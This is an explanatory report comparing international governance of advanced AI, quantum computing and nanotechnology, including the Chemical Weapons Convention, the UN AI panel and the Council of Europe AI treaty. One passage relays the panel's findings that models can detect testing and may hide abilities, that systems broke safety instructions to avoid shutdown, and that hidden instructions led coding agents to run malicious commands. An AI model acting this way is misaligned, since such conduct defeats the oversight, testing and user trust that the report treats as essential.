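# Global governance of advanced AI, quantum computing and mature nanotechnology: existing measures and their gaps

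## What a governance gap is and how coverage is judged

Governments manage the cross-border risks of new technologies through treaties, declarations, technical standards, export rules and expert bodies. Most of the measures on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and nanotechnology are designed for one field, one group of countries or one kind of harm, and no treaty covers all three technologies. Finding the gaps requires understanding the technologies, what each kind of measure can force anyone to do, and how to compare measures.

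### The three technologies

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is the most mature of the three fields. By late 2026 the models are mass-market products, and companies also run them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few firms, mostly American and Chinese, build them. People fear a range of harms. *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, a 2025 World Economic Forum opinion piece by Schive and Banin, pointed to viruses modified with the help of machine learning and gene editing, AI-generated disinformation in elections, and military crises that start with an algorithmic error. Other concerns are about the systems themselves. *Five Emerging Technologies to Act On Now*, by Graabak, Koomen and Reddel, noted in 2024 that engineers could not explain their own systems'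 behaviour and that scientists had reached no consensus on how to build them safely. Methods for steering and monitoring models are still imperfect.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1. For certain problems, this allows much faster methods than any known for ordinary computers. Two related technologies use the same physics. Quantum sensing uses single atoms or particles of light to measure things like gravity, magnetic fields and time very precisely. Quantum communication uses them to send information, mainly the keys for encrypted messages. According to *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sensors are close to field use, for instance in navigation without satellites, and China and the European Union are deploying early networks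 for exchanging keys. Computing is further behind. As of July 2025, no quantum computer had conclusively beaten ordinary computers on a useful problem, though experts thought one might within one to three years.

The main fear about quantum computing is that a large, reliable machine could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's data. Krelina notes that an adversary can intercept encrypted data now and store it until such a machine exists. No such machine is publicly known in late 2026, and estimates of when one will arrive differ widely.

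Nanotechnology covers two things that have little in common except size. Nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, have structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Manufacturers already sell products that contain them. They raise a familiar kind of chemical safety concern, because very small particles may be toxic in ways that the same substance in bulk is not, and traded goods carry them across borders. Mature nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, would use machines to build large products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. No such machine exists, although laboratories can position single atoms. The fear is that a small, cheap, general-purpose factory of this kind could make weapons quickly and with little for outsiders to see. The two need separate treatment because a safety rule for nanotubes in paint may have no bearing on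 molecular manufacturing.

### What each kind of measure can compel

A binding treaty is the strongest instrument available, but it creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it. Those duties normally fall on governments, so a company is bound only once its own government has passed a law to implement them.

Soft law consists of declarations, principles, guidelines and commitments that create no legal duty. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by mid-2025. Schive and Banin call it "a start", but insufficient. A government that endorses such a text and then ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. But governments can agree on soft law quickly, partly because they give up so little by signing.

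Technical standards fall between binding and voluntary measures. A standard is an agreed specification, such as one for how two devices exchange encryption keys. Bodies including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union publish them. Following a standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a large customer requires it. It can then constrain a firm more tightly than many treaties do, because a product that doesn't comply may not sell. This helps explain why Krelina sees disputes in those two bodies over quantum key exchange as a possible "strategic battleground".

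An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Groups of like-minded states coordinate their lists, as the Australia Group does for chemicals that could be used in weapons. National law enforces the controls, so an exporter who ships without a licence commits an offence at home. These controls do not restrict what a country makes for itself, and they cannot stop a supplier in a state outside the group. NTI, a security organisation in Washington, also records complaints that the Australia Group restricts trade with countries that are in good standing under the chemical weapons treaty.

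A scientific panel cannot compel anyone, but it can settle facts that negotiators would otherwise argue over. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) gives an example from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's scientific panel concluded that chemicals acting on the central nervous system, including fentanyl, are not riot control agents, because they can do serious lasting harm. The member states, which alone had the authority to act on this reasoning, decided in 2021 that police use of such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with the treaty.

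### Gaps and the five questions

A governance gap is a use, actor or risk of a technology that no international measure in operation covers. A treaty that lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force does not close a gap. Neither does a national law, however strict, because it applies only within one country.

Counting the members of governance initiatives can be a misleading way to judge coverage. *Embracing the Innovation Imperative*, an opinion piece published by Inter Press Service in August 2025, reported that 118 United Nations members, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. That is plainly a gap in who writes the rules. Whether it is also a gap in what the rules control depends on where the technology is built, because one absent state with a leading laboratory may matter more to the risk than fifty absent states without one.

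A rule can also reach an activity and do very little about it. Coverage, meaning what a measure reaches, is therefore a matter of degree, and five questions help to judge it:

1. Scope: which technology and which uses does the text cover?
2. Membership: which states and firms does it bind, and which important ones are outside?
3. Obligation: what must they do?
4. Checking: does anyone check?
5. Timing: does it act before harm or after it?

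The answers cannot be added up into a score, because one bad answer can make a measure ineffective even when the other four are good. For example, a broad declaration with no checking may achieve less than a narrow treaty with inspectors.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a yardstick

The Chemical Weapons Convention (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 1993) entered into force in April 1997. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* counts it among the most successful disarmament treaties. Its near-universal membership and inspections make it a demanding standard of comparison, though perhaps a slightly unfair one, because the worst chemical agents have almost no peaceful use. Making them also takes equipment and ingredients that an inspector can visit and sample, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

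The Convention does very well on scope because it defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The Convention's lists of named chemicals only determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit, so the ban already covers the use of poisons not yet invented as weapons. The definition is less clear about law enforcement, as the argument over fentanyl showed.

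The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 member states in December 2025. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* lists the four states outside it: Israel, which signed but never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which did neither. Several of these are in regions where a chemical arsenal would matter a great deal. The Convention applies to firms indirectly, through Article VII, which requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory, under criminal penalty, from doing what the state itself may not do. By November 2025, according to the OPCW, 131 members had comprehensive laws to do this and 62 had partial ones or none. So nearly three decades after the treaty took effect, about a third of its members have not fully extended its prohibitions to companies.

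Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy any they have, declare their stocks and relevant plants within 30 days of joining, report every year and admit inspectors. In *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, Arias (2025), then the OPCW's director-general, put the amount destroyed at more than 72,000 tonnes. The original deadline for the founding members was April 2007, but the OPCW's Executive Council extended it for nearly every state that held weapons, and the United States finished only in July 2023. Even a binding deadline turned out to be negotiable, although the states did eventually destroy their weapons.

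Checks include routine inspections, investigations of alleged use and challenge inspections. Routine inspections follow the lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Plants that handle Schedule 1 agents such as sarin face systematic inspection, while Schedules 2 and 3, which list chemicals with more commercial uses, require data reports and on-site visits. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Under Article IX, in the text held by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it cannot refuse the visit. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither of the two states concerned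 may take part in that decision. But a power to inspect does little if governments find it too awkward to use, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first five years, even though the United States was repeatedly accusing a fellow member of cheating.

Other weaknesses are part of the design. The OPCW's staff can open a case only if a member state asks. Members need not accept regular inspections of their riot control agents, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare but allows for policing. Laboratories working for the OPCW found one such agent, CS, in all three sets of samples that Ukraine supplied from its front lines, but the OPCW's missions had no mandate to establish who had used it. This is weak coverage and not a gap in the strict sense, since the prohibition applies and only the checking is missing. Money is also a constraint. Late payments forced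 the OPCW to use up its cash reserve in October 2025, and Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Syria is the hardest test the system has had. It joined in 2013 and declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, all of which the OPCW inspected and the international community destroyed. Arias recounts that inspectors soon realised the declaration was incomplete, and that Syria amended it 20 times, with 19 issues still open when the Assad government fell in December 2024. Inspectors had detected the deceit early but could not end it while the government resisted. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared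 aerial bombs in August 2026, under a new government that was cooperating.

The voting rules did make some difference. In November 2017, disagreement in the UN Security Council ended a joint inquiry into who was behind the Syrian attacks. The Convention's members gave the task to the OPCW the following June, which they could do because their Conference decides by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. Under a consensus rule, one state's objection would have been enough to stop them. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The organisation can also recommend collective measures, including sanctions, or refer a grave case to the Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions itself.

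The Convention acts before any harm, through its ban on development and production and its visits to industry, and after harm, through investigations and penalties. Penalties can take years, and Syria lost its vote about seven years after the first confirmed attack during its membership. The Convention's lists of chemicals can also be slow to change. Novichok nerve agents were illegal as weapons from the start because the Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, but members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury.

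Newer technologies may be weakening the advance checks. Arias argues that nanotechnology has shrunk laboratories, that 3D printing lets people make equipment without trade authorities noticing, and that automation leaves fewer staff who know what a plant is doing. By nanotechnology he presumably means miniaturised equipment, since molecular manufacturing does not exist. He also says quantum computing is already instrumental in designing new chemicals, which is hard to reconcile with Krelina's finding, a month later, that nobody had conclusively shown a practical advantage. His point about small, automated plants is harder to dismiss, because routine inspections go to the sites that governments declare.

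## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

The United Nations has started its work on AI with a panel of scientists who report on what the technology can do and a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. Neither has power over any state or company. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, started with a ban and inspectors to check compliance. The value of the AI panel and meeting depends on whether agreed facts make later rules easier to reach.

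### What resolution 79/325 set up

The UN Secretary-General's high-level advisers proposed a scientific panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments took up the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members sit, settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

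The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and they may add shorter thematic briefs. Their co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives them no right to demand data, test a model or visit a laboratory.

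The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss many subjects, from safety and human rights to open-source models and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. The first meeting had no mandate to negotiate.

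The resolution's preamble also limits both bodies' activities to "the non-military domain", excluding "artificial intelligence for military purposes". Negotiators tightened this wording over successive drafts. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, posted in June 2025, it described the focus of the resolution. By the fourth, dated 17 July, it restricted what the panel and the Dialogue could do.

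The panel treats the limit in the preamble as firm, although a preamble usually carries less weight than the numbered decisions that follow it. It has left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. If a government used AI to design a nerve agent for its army, the panel, as it reads its mandate, could not study AI's role, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention would forbid the weapon.

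### Forty members and a recorded vote

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly would then appoint. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not apply, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The members later elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

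Assemblies usually approve lists like this without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 states in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

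The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection is odd because the panel is not allowed to recommend rules, but a government that expects the panel's reports to lead to rules later has a reason to object early. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said had a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

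### The preliminary report

The members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, ahead of a fuller one due in 2027. Ressa told reporters at the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, that they wrote it in about a month and a half and that its figures run only through May. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) arranged its findings in seven domains:

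1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. applications in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

The panel found that AI capabilities were improving fast, and perhaps at an accelerating rate. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

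The panel finds that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Some companies hold back a model when it crosses a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it. The panel concludes that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas independent assessment is routine for medicines and aircraft.

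The tests are also becoming less useful. Models sometimes memorise published answers during training, and on a growing number of tests they score so close to full marks that the results no longer distinguish very capable models from better ones. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and one that can also deceive could hide a dangerous ability. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found that outsiders can make such systems act against their users by hiding instructions in documents or code. These attacks got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

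One of the report's case studies concerns Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same capability, so developers gave access only to selected organisations. That was probably a sensible decision, but the companies made it without any international body having a say. The panel cites the case as evidence of gaps in international governance.

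Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act on thin evidence or wait for clear evidence and risk acting too late. At the launch, Bengio gave the example of studies of AI's effect on employment, which take a year or two, so the models have changed by the time the results appear. Early results also conflict. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect.

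The panel says it does not yet know how far AI raises the risk that a private group could deliberately start a pandemic, although studies show that the expertise needed is falling. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them at company level, and found that they rarely measure real-world effects, so it cannot yet tell governments which policies work.

### What Geneva produced

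The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

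The meeting fell well short of that. It produced no treaty and no negotiated declaration. Its formal result was the co-chairs' summary, which came out in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
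- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Delegations probably converged on these because they are hard to object to. The same co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what a treaty would have to settle.

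One of those differences had already appeared in six months of consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice makes sense for countries with no frontier laboratory and little computing power, but it means that a forum where every state has an equal voice may spend more time on access to AI than on its dangers. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

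The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth. The European Union's speaker wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate.

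The most practical idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives without placing a regulator above them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican suggestion for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. This modest, technical work would be useful because countries cannot easily compare accidents they define differently. It was still only a proposal at the time of the Geneva meeting.

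### The plan for New York

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

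At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution names venues for the Dialogue only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, took this to mean that only one more session of the Dialogue was certain. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone but could give it less attention.

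### Whether shared evidence has to come first

Critics say the panel lacks both independence and power. The most detailed case on independence comes from Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. He also faults the resolution for leaving open how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by comparison, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. After the vote in February, Britain also urged the AI panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the procedure.

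The appointments were political in that governments made them. But after appointing the members, governments have less control over this panel than over the IPCC, where they review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a limited channel for government guidance and that richer countries fiercely opposed it. Weaker government control has allowed the panel to report every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. But governments may find it easier to ignore a text they never had to approve.

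The criticism that the panel and dialogue lack power is harder to answer. Chatham House says the Dialogue of Dialogues cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. This matters because, according to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

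He argued that proposing policies would make the panel's work very politicised and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. Decisions belong to the Dialogue, where states can argue about what they want. Ressa added that the lack of prescriptions makes the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. The report partly supports her claim, since the panel's 40 members, who include Americans, Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli, reached broad consensus on a text that warns of possible catastrophe. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence to be included.

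Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing the science of climate change and that this had not worked. The chemical weapons case suggests that governments might also need a formal way to act on the science. When the OPCW's scientists reached their finding on fentanyl, the member states had a treaty to apply it to and a conference that could vote on it. The AI panel reports its findings to a two-day meeting that has neither. Bengio's division of labour between scientists and politicians is sound, but the politicians' meeting cannot yet make decisions.

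The evidence dilemma also limits the reply. If clear proof may come too late, governments cannot wait for shared evidence to be complete before they start on rules. Guterres drew the same conclusion at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The case for the panel is strongest if negotiations on rules run alongside its work, but the UN has so far held no negotiations on binding rules for civilian AI.

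### The five questions

The panel and the Dialogue cover almost every civilian use of AI, a wider scope than most measures have. They do not cover military uses, or quantum computing and nanotechnology as subjects of their own, although the panel has mentioned a possible brief on applications of AI in the quantum field.

The Dialogue's best feature is that it is open to every UN member, including the 118 that belonged to none of the seven major AI initiatives. This partly addresses unequal representation in AI governance. The two states that matter most to frontier AI both have experts on the panel, but one of them voted against the panel's appointment. Companies may attend the Dialogue but have no obligations to it.

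Neither body gives states duties beyond those of ordinary UN membership. States do not have to adopt a finding, respond to it or pay for the work, since the resolution provides for staff support within existing resources and asks for voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, covered the panel's needs for the first report. Only the panel's members have new obligations, which are to disclose their conflicts of interest and take a substantial part in its work.

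The panel and dialogue set no rules, so nobody checks compliance. The panel could still act as a different kind of check if it could test developers' claims about their models, but it depends on published research and whatever the companies release.

The panel could do the most good by giving timely warnings. It looks for risks before they cause harm, and thematic briefs let it respond between annual reports. The Center on International Cooperation reported in November 2026 that the first briefs had begun to appear. However, the panel's warnings can restrain a developer only if a government acts on them, and the developer of Mythos had restricted access months before the panel described the problem.

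## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, unlike the UN, has finished a binding treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU) and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

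The Council of Europe's members drafted the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part. The treaty is called a "framework" because it sets out general principles that later agreements can supplement. In late 2026 it was still not in force.

### What states would have to do

Under Article 1, the treaty aims to make everything done with an AI system during its life "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). Its definition of an AI system has no capability threshold, so it covers a program that sorts job applications as well as a frontier model. In a report issued with the treaty, which is not an authoritative interpretation of it, the drafters explained that they wanted governments to apply their existing human rights duties to AI and did not mean to regulate AI technology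 as such or create new human rights (Council of Europe, 2024).

The treaty therefore deals mainly with harm to people's rights and to democratic institutions, for instance when a biased program denies someone a welfare payment. It has no article on loss of control, engineered pandemics or other catastrophes, and covers these risks only as threats to rights or democratic institutions.

A party, meaning a state that has ratified (or the EU), takes on four groups of duties:

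- Articles 4 and 5: protect human rights and democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely.
- Articles 6 to 13: put into practice principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.
- Articles 14 and 15: give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects enough information to challenge its decisions, a way to complain and an effective remedy, and seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine.
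- Article 16: identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate", and consider banning uses that the party itself judges incompatible with human rights or democracy.

Most of these articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose the phrase so that a state could comply through its existing laws, and they also accept official guidance, circulars and industry agreements as measures. One party might meet Article 16 by requiring safety tests for powerful models, and another by publishing advice.

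Only the drafters' commentary on Article 15 comes close to addressing the problem of controlling advanced AI. It suggests that where a system makes decisions that affect human rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. The article itself does not require such limits.

A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would monitor how the treaty works. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations, but it has no inspectors. It has no fixed timetable for meetings. The Council's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks.

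National bodies would do most of the checking. Each party must set up or designate at least one, and give it the independence, expertise and power it needs to oversee compliance. The drafters allow such a body to sit inside a government department if it is sufficiently separate from the people it oversees.

### The scope article, line by line

Article 3 limits the treaty to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It then deals in turn with public bodies, private companies, national security, research and defence.

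Public bodies get the strictest treatment. A party must apply the whole treaty to them at every level, from ministry to municipality, and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a company that runs a welfare system under a government contract.

Under the treaty, a party must "address" the risks created by companies acting on their own account, which build most frontier AI. It can apply the treaty's principles and duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", which the drafters say can be voluntary. The treaty therefore doesn't guarantee that a private laboratory will face a legal duty. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply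 the principles and duties to companies. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. The EU will apply the principles and duties through its AI Act, which it adopted before the treaty opened for signature.

The national security exemption lets a party exclude activities that protect its national security interests. It depends on the activity, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. Ordinary police work stays within the treaty as long as national security is not at stake, and so do dual-use systems insofar as their intended purpose is unrelated to national security. That distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which an intelligence agency and a bank might both use.

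The treaty's research exemption covers work on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could itself interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exempts most of the training of a frontier model. The exemption is partly temporary, because the drafters expect a system to comply in principle once it is available, including in how it was designed and developed. But the treaty does not define "made available for use". A company can run a powerful model internally before releasing it, or give access only to selected organisations, as happened with Mythos. A party to the treaty could plausibly argue that a model used only by its developer is still in research.

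Finally, the treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence". This excludes autonomous weapons, which states discuss separately in Geneva, and military uses of AI in intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. The UN panel and Dialogue also exclude military AI.

### Who has signed and who is bound

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

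By mid-June 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to Overheid.nl. The European Parliament had approved the EU's accession to the treaty in March, as CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) reported. The EU ratified it on 15 May and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the May and October pages of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). These are the only two known ratifications. Three more are needed, and at least two of them must come from Council member states because the EU is not one. If the last of the three arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

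No EU country has signed the treaty in its own right. The EU's ratification applies the treaty across EU territory, within the EU's legal powers, but counts as only one towards the five needed. Ratification probably changes little for companies, since the AI Act already applied to those that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including foreign ones.

The most important countries missing from the treaty are ones that build AI, including the United States and China, which have the most AI computing power. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed but are not known to have ratified, so the treaty's duties do not bind them. China, India and South Korea have not signed.

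China, India and South Korea cannot join the treaty yet. States that took no part in the drafting need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only after the treaty is in force and every party has consented. A single party could therefore keep China out.

### A cyberattack traced through the treaty

Suppose the treaty is in force and a private laboratory in a member country trains a frontier model. Criminals later use the model to break into a hospital's computers in another country.

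During training, the research exemption in Article 3 applies. It would stop applying if the laboratory tested the model's hacking skills in a way that could harm real people, for example on a live network. Even during training, Article 25 requires parties to share, "as appropriate", relevant information about risks that arise in research and in private companies. If the government learned that the model was unusually good at hacking, it would have some duty to tell the other parties, but the article would only encourage it to tell anyone else. The article does not oblige the laboratory to inform the government.

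After release, the treaty's effect depends largely on the government's declaration on private companies. A state that had made Norway's choice would have to apply Article 12, on reliability and security, and Article 16, on risk management, and might then require the laboratory to test for dangerous hacking ability before release. If the state had made Ukraine's choice, it could rely on other measures, perhaps a voluntary code. Article 16 also requires governments to consider a system's "context and intended use", which suits a recruitment program better than a general-purpose model that can be used in ways its developer never intended, such as attacking hospitals. A government could still treat such an attack as a potential impact on human rights, since patients might die, but it would be harder to treat the theft of trade secrets that way.

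The attack falls under criminal law, and a separate Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, deals with hacking. If the attackers worked for the member country's intelligence service, its government could invoke the AI treaty's national security exemption, and if they worked for its army, the treaty's defence exclusion would apply.

The hospital's patients would then look to Article 14, which requires remedies only for human rights violations, and only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them. Those obligations mostly protect people within the state's own jurisdiction, so patients abroad would have a difficult case. Their government could raise a dispute under Article 29 only if it was also a party to the treaty. That article provides for negotiation, or another peaceful method that both sides accept, and creates no court that could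 order compensation.

The treaty's main effect in this case would therefore come before release, and only if the laboratory's home government had chosen a strict approach.

### Whether the exemptions are justified

Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected its scope, including how it treats public authorities and private actors. The defence exclusion fits this account especially well because the drafters copied it from the Council's Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's remit.

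On national security, the drafters reply that human rights treaties continue to apply, so any interference with rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the exemption permits abuse. However, general human rights treaties do not spell out duties to document an AI system's risks or test it before use. The AI treaty adds these duties, and the exemption lets governments avoid them.

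The treaty relies on existing law and on professional and ethical standards to govern research, in order to leave room for innovation. This approach may be enough for a university project, but it is less convincing for frontier AI, where someone could steal a model before release or a model could evade its developer's control during testing. The exception for risky tests would help only if someone recognised the danger in advance.

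Campaigners have opposed letting each party choose how to address risks from private companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, urged full inclusion of the private sector, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The drafters argue that legal systems differ and that each party is best placed to choose its own rules. They add that parties must address these risks whatever method they choose, and they expect those that choose other measures to develop their approaches over time.

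The campaigners have the stronger argument. Private companies build most of the leading models, and the declarations by Norway and the EU show that the treaty can workably be applied to them directly. A stricter text might have discouraged some countries from signing, perhaps including the United States. But signing without ratifying does not bring a country's laboratories under the treaty's duties, so any concession made to win signatures has achieved little so far.

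### The five questions

The treaty applies broadly to civilian AI throughout a system's life, with large exceptions in Article 3. It does not regulate quantum computing or nanotechnology.

The treaty's main weakness is its membership, because it closes no governance gap until enough signatories ratify it for it to enter into force. Even then, a federal state may limit its commitment. Its central government would be bound, but would only have to encourage its states or provinces to act on matters the constitution leaves to them. Any party can also leave with three to four months' notice.

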